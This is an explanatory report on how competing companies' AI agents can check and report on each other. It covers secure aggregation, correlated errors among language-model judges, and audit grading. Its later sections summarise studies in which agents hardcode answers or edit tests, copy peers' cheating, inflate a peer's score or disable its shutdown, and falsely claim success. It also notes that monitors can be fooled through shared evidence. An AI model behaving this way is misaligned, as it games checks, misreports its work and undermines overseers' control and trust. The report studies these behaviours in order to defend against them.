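*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a simple version in which each participant splits its number into random shares and sends one to each of several servers. The agents can act as the servers. Suppose A, B and C sent out 15, 40 and 50 records. Each agent picks three random numbers whose sum, keeping only the last three digits, equals its count. It keeps one of these shares and sends one to each of the other two agents. Each agent then adds up the shares it holds and publishes the result.

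| Count | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 15 | 412 | 833 | 770 |
| B: 40 | 205 | 918 | 917 |
| C: 50 | 660 | 101 | 289 |
| Published sum | 277 | 852 | 976 |

The published sums add up to 2,105, which gives a total of 105. B holds one random-looking share of A's count and learns nothing from it. If B and C pooled everything they knew, they could work out A's count, but they could do that anyway by subtracting their own counts from the total.

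The simple version hides the counts but doesn't verify them. B could enter 950, which acts like −50 in this arithmetic, and reduce the total from 105 to 15. Prio prevents this with proofs that a hidden number is within an allowed range, such as 0 to 100. But B could still enter 10 instead of 40, and Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh state that Prio can't detect a false value within the range. Whoever adds up the shares can also lie. If C publishes 876 instead of 976, the total becomes 5. Prio needs only one honest server to protect privacy, but all the servers must be honest for the result to be correct. *Distributed HDMM* (2025) points out a similar weakness in systems where a single server produces the total.

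A total calculated in the evening also comes too late to prevent a breach, but allowances can prevent one. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018) describes this approach for databases with several copies. Each copy gets part of a shared quantity and can use it without asking the others. When its part runs out, it must stop or coordinate with a copy that has some left. If the seven agents start with allowances of 14 records each and A needs to send 40, it can first obtain allowances for 26 more from the others. The allowances still add up to 98, and less of the limit goes unused than with fixed quotas.

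Lost messages can undermine this. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which two workers have permission for one payment each. The second makes its payment. The first requests its payment but never gets a reply, so its controller assumes that the request failed and releases the permission. The second worker uses it, and then the first payment goes through after all. The workers have made three payments with permission for two, although each calculation looked reasonable. Zhu and Wang treat the permission for an uncertain action as used until someone proves that the action didn't happen. Their system needs a trusted gateway for the actions and doesn't tolerate Byzantine infrastructure. Without such a gateway, G could promise the same ten records to both A and B. They would have to compare G's signed promises to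 notice.

### Missing reports and undeclared scope

If F doesn't report its count and the other six agents sent 70 records in total, the group can't treat F's count as zero. If agents have allowances, it can assume F sent all 14 of the records it was allowed, so the total is at most 84 unless F exceeded its allowance. Without allowances, the six reports give no upper limit on the total. A missing report is a bigger problem in secure summation. If F distributes its shares but never publishes its sum, the remaining sums add up to a meaningless number, so any agent can block the result.

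Missing reports also affect estimates of how often D breaks the consent rule. Suppose that, besides the 1,110 reported transfers, 13 of which were breaches, receipts show another 200 transfers by D that no agent reported on. The breach rate across all 1,310 could be anywhere from 1.0 per cent, if none of the 200 was a breach, to 16.3 per cent, if all were. Leaving out the 200 means assuming that their breach rate is the same as that of the rest, which is doubtful if agents decide whether to report a transfer after learning whether it was a breach.

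A report can also have gaps that its reader doesn't notice. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of their content. For 74 of them, the software had stopped reading at exactly its size limit. A hash of such a partial reading is correct, and a signature on it would be valid, but the hash is evidence only about the beginning of the file.

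They therefore want every important record to include its scope: whether the observation was completed, which population it came from, and what was left out and why. If a record lacks this information, an agent relying on it may draw conclusions only about the part observed. Suppose B reports that it checked 1,000 lines of D's log and found nine breaches, but its software couldn't read 100 of the lines. The breach rate is 1 per cent among the 900 lines it read, and between 0.9 and 10.9 per cent among all 1,000.

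Declared scopes also show where reports overlap and where they leave gaps. If B checked lines 1 to 500 and C checked lines 401 to 900, A should count any breach in lines 401 to 500 only once, and it has no evidence about lines 901 to 1,000. But B can claim to have read lines it skipped, and A can find out only by checking some of those lines itself.

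## When the checkers share the same blind spots

Suppose B, C and E have different owners, and all three read D's whole log, truthfully declare what they read, and report no breaches. None of them is being lenient toward D, but they can still all be wrong for the same reason. If they run the same base model, or models trained on much the same text, they may misread the same unusual consent form. If they open files with the same tool and it stops after the first page, none of them will see a withdrawal of consent on page two. A false entry in a shared customer database would mislead all three, and an ambiguous rule might too.

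Shared errors weaken any method that counts reports. Five signatures are weak evidence if the same misreading can affect all five signers. Similarly, a group that can identify up to three bad testers may fail when a fault in shared software makes four testers bad at once.

### The effective number of independent reports

The correlation r measures how closely two agents' errors coincide. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents always err on the same items. If each agent errs with probability p, both err on the same item with probability p² + r·p(1 − p). With p at 10 per cent and r at 0.4, both err on 4.6 per cent of items, compared with 1 per cent if their errors are independent.

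To find out how much a group of n such agents is worth, score each report 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. One score has variance p(1 − p). The average of n scores has variance

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

because each score tends to move with the n − 1 others. The average of m independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent reports:

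m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If D's six peers all check it and their errors have an average correlation of 0.4, they are equivalent to 6/(1 + 5 × 0.4) = 2 independent checkers. Adding more checkers with the same average correlation raises that number toward a limit of 1/0.4 = 2.5, so even a thousand would be equivalent to no more than 2.5 independent checkers.

A relying agent can use this to roughly correct its estimates. Suppose A thinks it 10 per cent likely that C leaked a record, and three peers, each with a reliability of 0.75, accuse C. If their errors are independent, each accusation triples the odds, and the probability rises to 75 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the three accusations count as 1.67 independent ones. The odds rise by a factor of about 3^1.67, or 6.2, and the probability rises to 41 per cent.

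### How many votes a panel of models is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1 per cent).

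The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Giving more accurate models more weight raised the panel's accuracy only to 72.2 per cent, even though Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, and 1.99 on a separate task where the models chose the better of two responses. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, though this estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

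In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) also had models choose the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an effective number of 3.51 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had an effective number of only 1.41. But on the same 400 pairs, the three leading models' majority vote was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the ten small judges, counting ties as wrong. The effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, so a relying agent also needs to know how often each judge errs.

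*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check whether a product description supported a stated detail, such as a colour. The error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so the 21 configurations were worth about 2.6 independent judges.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models | 0.39 | 2.18 |
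| Hossain and colleagues: five small models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.51 |
| Hossain and colleagues: three leading models | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Scarinci and colleagues: seven models, three prompts each | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The product panel was 95 per cent accurate, against 92 per cent for its best member. This comparison is biased in the panel's favour, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label as correct whenever the panel agreed with it, which happened for 89 per cent of the products. However, an expert who rechecked 400 of those products overturned only 3 per cent of the labels, and none of the 100 on which the panel was unanimous. Unanimity therefore seems to be much better evidence on concrete questions than on Kohli's sentences.

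These panels judged short texts, so they offer only indirect evidence about agents that judge each other's conduct. Interpreting a consent form is a similar task, but finding a breach in a long log also requires keeping track of many actions. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence by having models check whether research reports and the records of programming agents met specific requirements. The errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1 per cent on the reports and 20.6 per cent on the programming records.

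The models' errors may be less independent than they appear, because the models made few errors to begin with. If "overlap" means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, independent errors at similar rates would overlap by only about 4 and 7 per cent. The reported figures then imply a correlation of a little over 0.2, and the three models would be worth about two independent ones.

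The models also erred in different directions on the programming records. GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as required, which in our group would lead to false accusations. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps, which would lead to false clearances.

### Does a different model family help?

Scarinci and colleagues found a clear benefit from mixing model families. Three judges from three families had an average accuracy of 91.8 per cent, compared with 89.9 per cent for three judges from one family with different prompts. Kohli found hardly any benefit. The correlation between errors was only 0.047 higher within families than across them, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each family even reduced the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93.

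The two studies made different comparisons. In Scarinci and colleagues' panel, a "same-family" pair is one model with two prompts, so the result shows that a new model adds more than a new prompt. Kohli compared different models from the same company but had only two such pairs. This difference between the studies doesn't settle the matter, because Hossain and colleagues also used one model per family with two prompts and got contradictory results. Errors were less correlated within families than across them by 0.078 on one dataset, and more correlated by 0.19 on another.

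*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers far more models. According to *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying claims in agent networks, the study compared more than 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The correlation was higher within model families but persisted across companies. This matters for peer checks because a judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. If D wrongly reads "fraud checks" as covering address checks and B would read it the same way, B will clear D.

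Programs written by AI show a similar pattern. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Combining three or five programs from different models achieved 43 or 44 per cent of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model wrote all the programs, the figure was less than 30 per cent.

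Some shared errors come from the specification rather than the models. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 48 programs written by AI agents produced 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the faults came from a few weaknesses in the specification. Knight and Leveson found in 1986 that programs written separately by people also failed together far more often than they would by chance. The seven companies might therefore prevent more errors by defining "outside service" precisely than by buying different models.

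### Faults that every checker misses

Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly independent components. Let g be the chance that a fault is of a kind that all checkers miss for a shared reason, and q the chance that each checker independently misses any other fault. The chance that a fault escapes k checkers is

g + (1 − g)q^k

With g = 0.1 and q = 0.2, one checker misses 28 per cent of faults. The last column shows the results if checkers with the same individual miss rate erred independently.

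| Checkers | Faults missed, with a common cause | Faults missed, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| 6 | 10.0% | 0.05% |

Adding more checkers of the same kind never reduces the share of missed faults below 10 per cent. A fourth such checker reduces it from 10.7 to 10.1 per cent. A fourth checker that also misses 28 per cent of faults, but independently of the first three, would reduce it to 3.0 per cent.

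Estimating g from correlations between pairs of checkers is hard. Ghanem and Al-Bander treated Kohli's nine judges as worth two votes and assumed that each checker misses 10 per cent of faults. This gives a g of 4.6 per cent, which they stress is the highest value consistent with the data. Checkers' errors may also be correlated because some faults are harder to find than others, even if none is impossible to find. In one such model, with the same miss rate and correlation, nine checkers miss only 0.9 per cent of faults. The two explanations predict different results only for three or more checkers, so testing pairs can't tell them apart.

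### Grading an audit's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander's three scales for grading an audit, of which the lowest score decides, are roughly as follows:

| Grade | Control of the auditor | Components shared with the audited agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider could alter |
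| 2 | A separate organisation paid by the audited party | Different model family, supplier and tools | Signed records in a log with outside witnesses |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, which has enforceable access | No shared trained component, and a separate route to the data | Records made inside attested hardware, or with a verifiable model run |

If D refuses to disclose its model, B's audit can score at most 1 for shared components. The control scale doesn't quite fit peers because D doesn't pay B, but B may still gain from accusing a competitor.

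Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated what share of the faults missed by an agent each kind of audit would find and report. In the worst of four fault types, an outside firm using the agent's own model family would catch 8.9 per cent, while an internal team with different models, a fixed rule-checking program and attested records would catch 51.6 per cent. This suggests that a company may gain more from changing the auditor's technology than from hiring an outsider.

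However, these percentages were calculated from a model, not measured in real audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed that common causes account for 90 per cent of an auditor's misses at grade 0 for shared components, 70 per cent at grade 1, and 5 per cent at grade 3. They also assumed that an internal team reports 60 per cent of the faults it finds, a firm paid by the audited party 90 per cent, and an auditor appointed by a third party all of them. Only the common-cause share at grade 2, 46 per cent, draws on a measurement, and it combines the result from Kohli's panel with the assumed 10 per cent miss rate. If grade 3 offers no more protection than grade 2 against faults that the fixed program can't check, the internal team's figure falls from 51.6 to 30.6 per cent.

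### Checks that fail differently

Asking the same model to vote repeatedly removes only its random errors, not mistakes it makes every time. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. *trajectory-judge* (2026) gives an example of an error that more votes may not fix. An agent ended its reply to a customer by falsely claiming to have cancelled a subscription. A judge model reviewed all six of the agent's steps and approved the record with a confidence of 0.92.

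A conventional program that checks fixed rules doesn't interpret text the way a model does. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examined 456 runs by a telephone company's customer-service agent. A check of the final outcomes flagged 231 runs, and adding a rule checker raised the total to 391. In one run that had counted as a success, the agent read that a customer's contract had ended but restored the phone line anyway.

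A third method, which looked for warning signs early in a run, agreed with the outcome check on 161 runs, compared with the 93 expected by chance. Huang doesn't treat this as confirmation, because the warning method's labels came from the outcome check. No method flagged 49 of the runs, but Huang doesn't count these as compliant, because the methods check only some of the requirements.

Using a different kind of AI as a checker may not remove shared blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested decision models, which are cheaper and faster than language-model judges, and found that both kinds tend to err in the same places. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. But *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) found that a statistical monitor and a language-model judge missed different kinds of fault. The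 monitor was better at detecting faults in what an agent did than in what it said. However, it caught only 4.8 per cent of failed runs in one outside collection and 31.1 per cent of unsafe runs in another, so it would be a weak check by itself.

Even very different checkers can fail together if they read the same data. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of monitors that approve agents' actions, in which every reliable way of fooling them went through a shared source of evidence. If B's language model and C's rule checker both use the consent form in D's file, one forged form deceives both. C could instead ask A for the original, since the customer is A's. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a rule checker inherits the faults of any connector it uses to read its records.

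The companies can measure how much their checkers' errors overlap by planting cases with known answers. Suppose they mix 200 invented consent forms into the agents' ordinary work, and B and C each misread 20, including 11 that both misread. The correlation of their errors is (0.055 − 0.1²)/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5. Each company could write some of the forms and publish a hash of the answers beforehand, so that they don't rely on a single examiner. Its own agent's results on those forms wouldn't count.

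Hossain and colleagues recommend about 100 trusted examples for choosing a voting method, and Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled after about 200 items. But Kohli's models were wrong on about a third of the items, and agents that misread only 5 per cent of forms would need about 1,300 forms to make as many errors. Some forms must also be free of faults, because an agent that flags everything will catch every planted fault. One small judge in *trajectory-judge* flagged 397 of 400 records.

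The average correlation can hide a group of judges that fail together. Hossain and colleagues simulated errors concentrated among judges that tend to favour a response because of its position. As these errors became more common, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority verdicts became less reliable. In the unaltered data, removing one group of judges with correlated errors would have corrected 104 of 319 wrong majority verdicts. The companies should therefore also check which agents fail on the same forms.

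Planted cases reveal only the blind spots that somebody thought to test. If all seven companies forget that customers sometimes withdraw consent in a handwritten note, none of the 200 forms will contain such a note.

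## Whether AI agents report each other truthfully

A checker that recognises a breach still has to report it. System-level diagnosis assumes that every good tester does, and PeerReview needs at least one honest witness that does. Experiments from 2026 suggest that language models differ greatly in whether they report breaches.

### Reporting a peer that admits to cheating

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) put 1,260 agents into 420 teams of three. All the agents in a team ran the same model, one of seven. Each agent had to write a short program that passed five tests, but the fifth test contradicted the instructions. For example, one task asked for the usual leap-year rule, while the test expected 1900 to be a leap year. An honest agent could only leave the test failing and explain why, but an agent could cheat by editing the test or by hardcoding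 the answer, making the program return the expected value for that one input. The instructions added pressure by mentioning three failed attempts and told agents not to discuss their tasks.

Ozer and colleagues controlled a fourth member of each team. After the others had run the tests, in some teams it posted in the team chat that it had hardcoded its answer and that everyone did so. In others, it posted that it had left the test failing and reported the problem. In the remaining third, it posted nothing. The researchers told half of all teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat.

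The instructions didn't ask agents to report on each other. When the fourth member admitted to cheating, 31.0 per cent of agents that expected an auditor mentioned this in their final report to the user, as did 29.0 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. The choice of model mattered far more:

| Model | Read the peer's message | Cheated, silent peer | Cheated, honest peer | Cheated, cheating peer | Reported the cheating peer |
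|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90–97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 78% | 45% | 98% | 0–20% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85% | 78% | 73% | 90% | 0–20% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 83% | 73% | 77% | 0–20% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96% | 100% | 98% | 98% | 0–20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

These rates imply that the two Claude models wrote 108 of the 126 reports, and that the other five models reported the peer in only 6 per cent of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol could not have reported the peer because it submitted its work as soon as the tests passed and never opened the chat.

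An agent's silence is therefore evidence that no violation occurred only if the agent would have reported one. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that D leaked a record, and knows that D would have told B. If B reports such admissions 93 per cent of the time, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on average, B's silence lowers the probability of a leak to 0.7 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent if B reports them only 6 per cent of the time.

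The agents that reported the peer told the user. Only two of them, both running Claude Opus, also answered the peer in the chat. In our example of seven companies, each agent's own company takes the user's place. B might tell its company that D leaks records, but the other five companies would learn of it only if B or its company passed the report on.

In this experiment, the models that never cheated were also the ones that reported cheating. This fits the assumption in system-level diagnosis that compliant agents are honest testers, but two models from one company are weak evidence for it.

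### How a peer changes an agent's own conduct

Across all seven models, 62.9 per cent of agents cheated when the fourth team member said nothing, 66.2 per cent after it admitted to cheating, and 55.7 per cent after it described the honest solution. These averages understate the effect on the other models, because several models always or never cheated whatever this peer did. Among agents of the same model with the same task, a cheating peer roughly doubled the odds of cheating, and an honest peer cut them by about two thirds. However, an honest peer did not reduce cheating in a small additional test with teams of mixed models.

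Timing helps explain why some models didn't react to the peer's message. In 86 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol had written the expected answer into its program before the peer posted anything. DeepSeek and Qwen usually tried an honest solution first, so the message reached them while they were still deciding.

Some agents also adopted the peer's excuse. Of those that cheated, 13.7 per cent described cheating as normal when the peer had called it normal, compared with 3.4 per cent when the peer was silent. Some called it the team's norm, although only one teammate had mentioned it.

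Mentioning an auditor unexpectedly raised the share of agents that broke the rule against discussing their tasks from 3.2 to 6.3 per cent. Most of their posts pointed out the faulty test, so the agents may have seen a monitored chat as a place to report problems.

### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with similar faulty tests, most of them on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. The instructions forbade cheating, and only 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' programs, which marked those that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

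Cheating could also start without a bad example. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one cheat could spread. Each agent saw six neighbours' latest programs, unlabelled. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent within three rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12 per cent after three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, against 2 per cent of the rest. This last comparison may misstate the neighbours' influence, because chance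 alone did not decide which agents had a cheating neighbour in later rounds. But agents also copied cheats in the team experiments, where Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

The cheating did not always continue. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate test, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent.

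Some models resist bad examples better than others, but the ranking changes from one experiment to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which Vaid showed it an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing one. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they learned to tamper with the testing software, then gave those models' programs to other models as references. With ten references from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 tampered in 84.9 per cent of its own programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4 per cent, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 per cent. The companies therefore can't infer how an agent will behave from who made its model or from tests of an earlier version.

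### When the bad minority grows

Our seven agents can tolerate three bad agents in diagnosis and two in voting over the ordinary internet, but Vaid's results make it risky to treat the number of bad agents as fixed. Suppose G breaks the consent rule, the other six see it, and each independently copies G with a probability of 44 per cent. On average, 3.6 agents will then be bad, including G. The chance of exceeding the limit is 54 per cent for diagnosis and 82 per cent for voting.

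Randomly chosen witnesses can also become bad through copying, because D's witnesses read D's log, including any violations in it. As an illustration, if this raises each witness's chance of being bad from 20 to 44 per cent, the chance that all four are bad rises from 0.16 to 3.7 per cent. However, an agent that cheats at programming might still report a peer accurately, and a witness that replays logs with ordinary software can't copy the violations in them.

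Catching a violation doesn't necessarily stop it from spreading. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Wrongly accepting a cheat spreads it further. When the record marked a cheat as accepted, 96 per cent of agents copied it, and 68 per cent still did when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

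Early warnings worked much better than late ones. After an honest agent's warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82 per cent did if it was already marked as accepted. Warnings from more than one honest agent also helped. When the record showed six teammates, one of whom had cheated, and the cheat was unlabelled, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The seven companies should therefore circulate accusations quickly and avoid clearing an agent before they have checked it. They could also send the details of a violation only to those who need them as evidence, so that other agents don't learn how to cheat the same way.

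### Going easy on a peer

A checker may also distort its report because of what will happen to the peer. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), models working for a fictional company had to assess another model or manage its files, and doing the job faithfully would lead to that model's shutdown. In one task, the checker scored 20 of the peer's answers, which the researchers had designed to fall below the passing mark. Nobody asked the checkers to protect the peer, but all eight models sometimes did, for instance by inflating its score or disabling the shutdown mechanism.

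Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that, in the most extreme case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled a peer's shutdown in 99.7 per cent of trials when the two had worked well together. This rate measures sabotage, not how often a checker would inflate a score. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to complete such tasks and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal harms a relying agent less than a falsified score does, because the agent knows that the assessment is missing.

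As a control, Potter and colleagues varied the history between the two models, summarised in a trust score from 2.1 to 9.5 out of 10. The checkers protected cooperative peers most, but also some uncooperative ones. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of this effect in most scenarios, but its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran their own unchanged test on that model.

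The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models tested protected the employee about as much as they protected the AI peer, so loyalty among AI systems probably doesn't explain their behavior. They may be overapplying a general reluctance to cause harm, or playing a loyal colleague because the story suggests that role.

Critics of similar experiments blame the instructions. Kahn reports that a Google DeepMind team found that models schemed to avoid their own shutdown mainly when prompts stressed the importance of their goal, and almost never otherwise. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that its prompts contained no such language. Unclear priorities might still play a part. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting its own shutdown once the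 prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. For our group, a similar instruction would be to report D's breaches accurately even if this leads to D's expulsion. The companies could also have each agent submit only its evidence and use a fixed rule to decide on expulsion.

### Claims to have finished

Agents can also mislead each other about their own work, for example by falsely announcing that they have fixed a fault. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked ten announcements of fixes on AITRAP, a platform with 19 AI agents. In each one, an agent claimed that a specific file now contained a specific safeguard. Four of the ten claims failed the check.

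This is weak evidence that agents invent fixes. Ten claims are too few to estimate a general rate, and one of the researchers operated the account that made the announcements. The safeguard also existed in all four failed cases. Twice it was in a different file, once it was in a file with the right name but in another folder, and once it was in the files searched, though Lei and Lei could not reproduce the reason for that failure. A peer that relied on this check might therefore have falsely accused the announcer of inventing four fixes. The check also did not establish that any of the safeguards worked, because Lei and Lei looked at the code without running it.

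In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks. They compared each agent's final message with the result of running the task's grading program again on the saved output. If the agent claimed success and the second grading confirmed a failure, they counted the claim as false. Grading again matters because an error in the recorded score could make a truthful claim look false. Every model made some false claims of success. The method doesn't show whether an agent knew its claim was false, so it can't distinguish mistakes from dishonesty.

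True claims of success can also mislead. Sediqin and colleagues cite Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found that in 27 to 78 per cent of reported successes the agent had reached the correct result but broken the required procedure. D, for example, could check an address correctly but send the record without consent. Only 19 of the 84 passing results on the professional tasks met all of Sediqin and colleagues' checks, which also covered whether the agent had done the work and whether five further runs gave consistent results.

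Asking another language model to read the claim is not a reliable substitute for checking the result. Sediqin and colleagues also cite Advani and colleagues, who found that confident wording affects the verdicts of language models used as judges. The best judge scored no more than 0.65 at telling false claims of success from true ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### How far the experiments apply to real groups

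Scripted peers let researchers isolate the effect of a single message, but they make reporting unusually easy. Ozer and colleagues' fourth agent confessed without being asked, whereas D would probably hide a leak. If B notices half of D's breaches and reports 90 per cent of those, the group hears about only 45 per cent. The experiment counted reports only in teams whose peer had admitted to cheating, so it does not measure how often agents make false accusations.

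The programming tasks were artificial because no program could pass every test without cheating. Agents that can finish a job honestly may cheat less often, so the cheating rates are a poor estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Sediqin and colleagues examined claims from more realistic tasks, but the agents making those claims were not reporting on other agents.

None of these experiments reproduced the long-term interests of competing companies. Ozer and colleagues' agents worked together once, for at most 20 turns each, and had no future business to protect. In our group, B might keep quiet about D because D sends it customers, or falsely accuse D to win D's customers.

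The companies could get more realistic evidence by using planted cases to test reporting as well as the reading of consent forms. D could tell each peer about an invented breach on one day and an unusual but permitted transfer on another, and the companies could record which peers reported each one. They would have to repeat the test whenever a company changed its model.

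## Making false reports costly

The seven companies may gain from false reports because they are business partners and competitors. They can penalise false reports, but a penalty deters lying only if somebody exposes the lies often enough.

### Spot checks and bonds

Suppose B gains g if a false clearance stands and loses L if a check exposes it. If the group checks B's reports with probability q, and a check always finds the truth, B's expected profit from lying is (1 − q)g − qL. Lying doesn't pay when

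q > g/(g + L)

With g = $10 and L = $200, the threshold is 10/210, or 4.8 per cent, so checking one report in 20 is enough. If checks expose only 60 per cent of false clearances, the group has to check 7.9 per cent of reports. A larger gain from lying can raise the threshold much more. If G can gain $1,000 from a false accusation, a $200 penalty deters it only if the group checks more than 83 per cent of accusations. A penalty of $20,000 would bring the threshold back to 4.8 per cent.

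A liar could leave before anyone collects the penalty, so the group can demand a bond, a deposit that an attester loses if someone shows its attestation to be false. Someone then has to rule on disputes, and *EigenAI* (2026) describes a procedure for doing so in a service that runs language models. A committee, drawn in proportion to its members' deposits, reruns the disputed computation inside protected hardware. If at least two thirds of the members find that the output differs from the original by even one byte, the operator forfeits its bond, part of which goes to the challengers and the committee. A rerun can't settle some disputes, such as whether a vaguely worded consent form covers address checks.

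*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes that attesters post a bond when they test other agents. The attester publishes a signed transcript of the test, including the random seed, so that anyone can repeat it. If a rerun shows that the attester inflated the result, its bond goes to the agent that relied on it. B could test D on 200 invented consent forms this way, and C could rerun the test if D still used the same model. But the rerun wouldn't reveal that B had picked easy forms. Mittal acknowledges that an attester can profit from colluding with the agent it tests until others notice that the agent performs worse than promised, and that some abilities are too expensive to retest. The paper analyzes the proposal theoretically but reports no experiments.

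### Bonds that shrink

Many protocols take only part of a bond for each offence. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that this weakens deterrence over time. Suppose B has a bond of $1,000 and loses a fifth of what remains whenever a check exposes a lie. B gains $10 from each lie and keeps the money even if caught. With checks on 5 per cent of reports, the expected penalty for the first lie is $10, the same as the gain. After B's first loss, its bond is $800 and the expected penalty for the next lie is only $8, which is less than the gain.

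To make constant lying unprofitable, the initial bond S has to satisfy

qaS ≥ g(1 + δqa/(1 − δ))

where a is the share of the bond that B loses each time and δ is roughly the chance that B stays for another round. If δ is 0.95, B's bond must be $1,190. If δ is 0.99, it must be $1,990. Taking the whole bond and expelling the liar removes the problem, and so would making B top up its bond before it reports again.

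Shang and colleagues calculated that operators in three existing protocols, including EigenAI, could earn 1.5 to 8 per cent more by always running a cheaper model than they had promised. All three protocols pass the simple one-round test. The figures come from the protocols' parameters, not from observed cheating.

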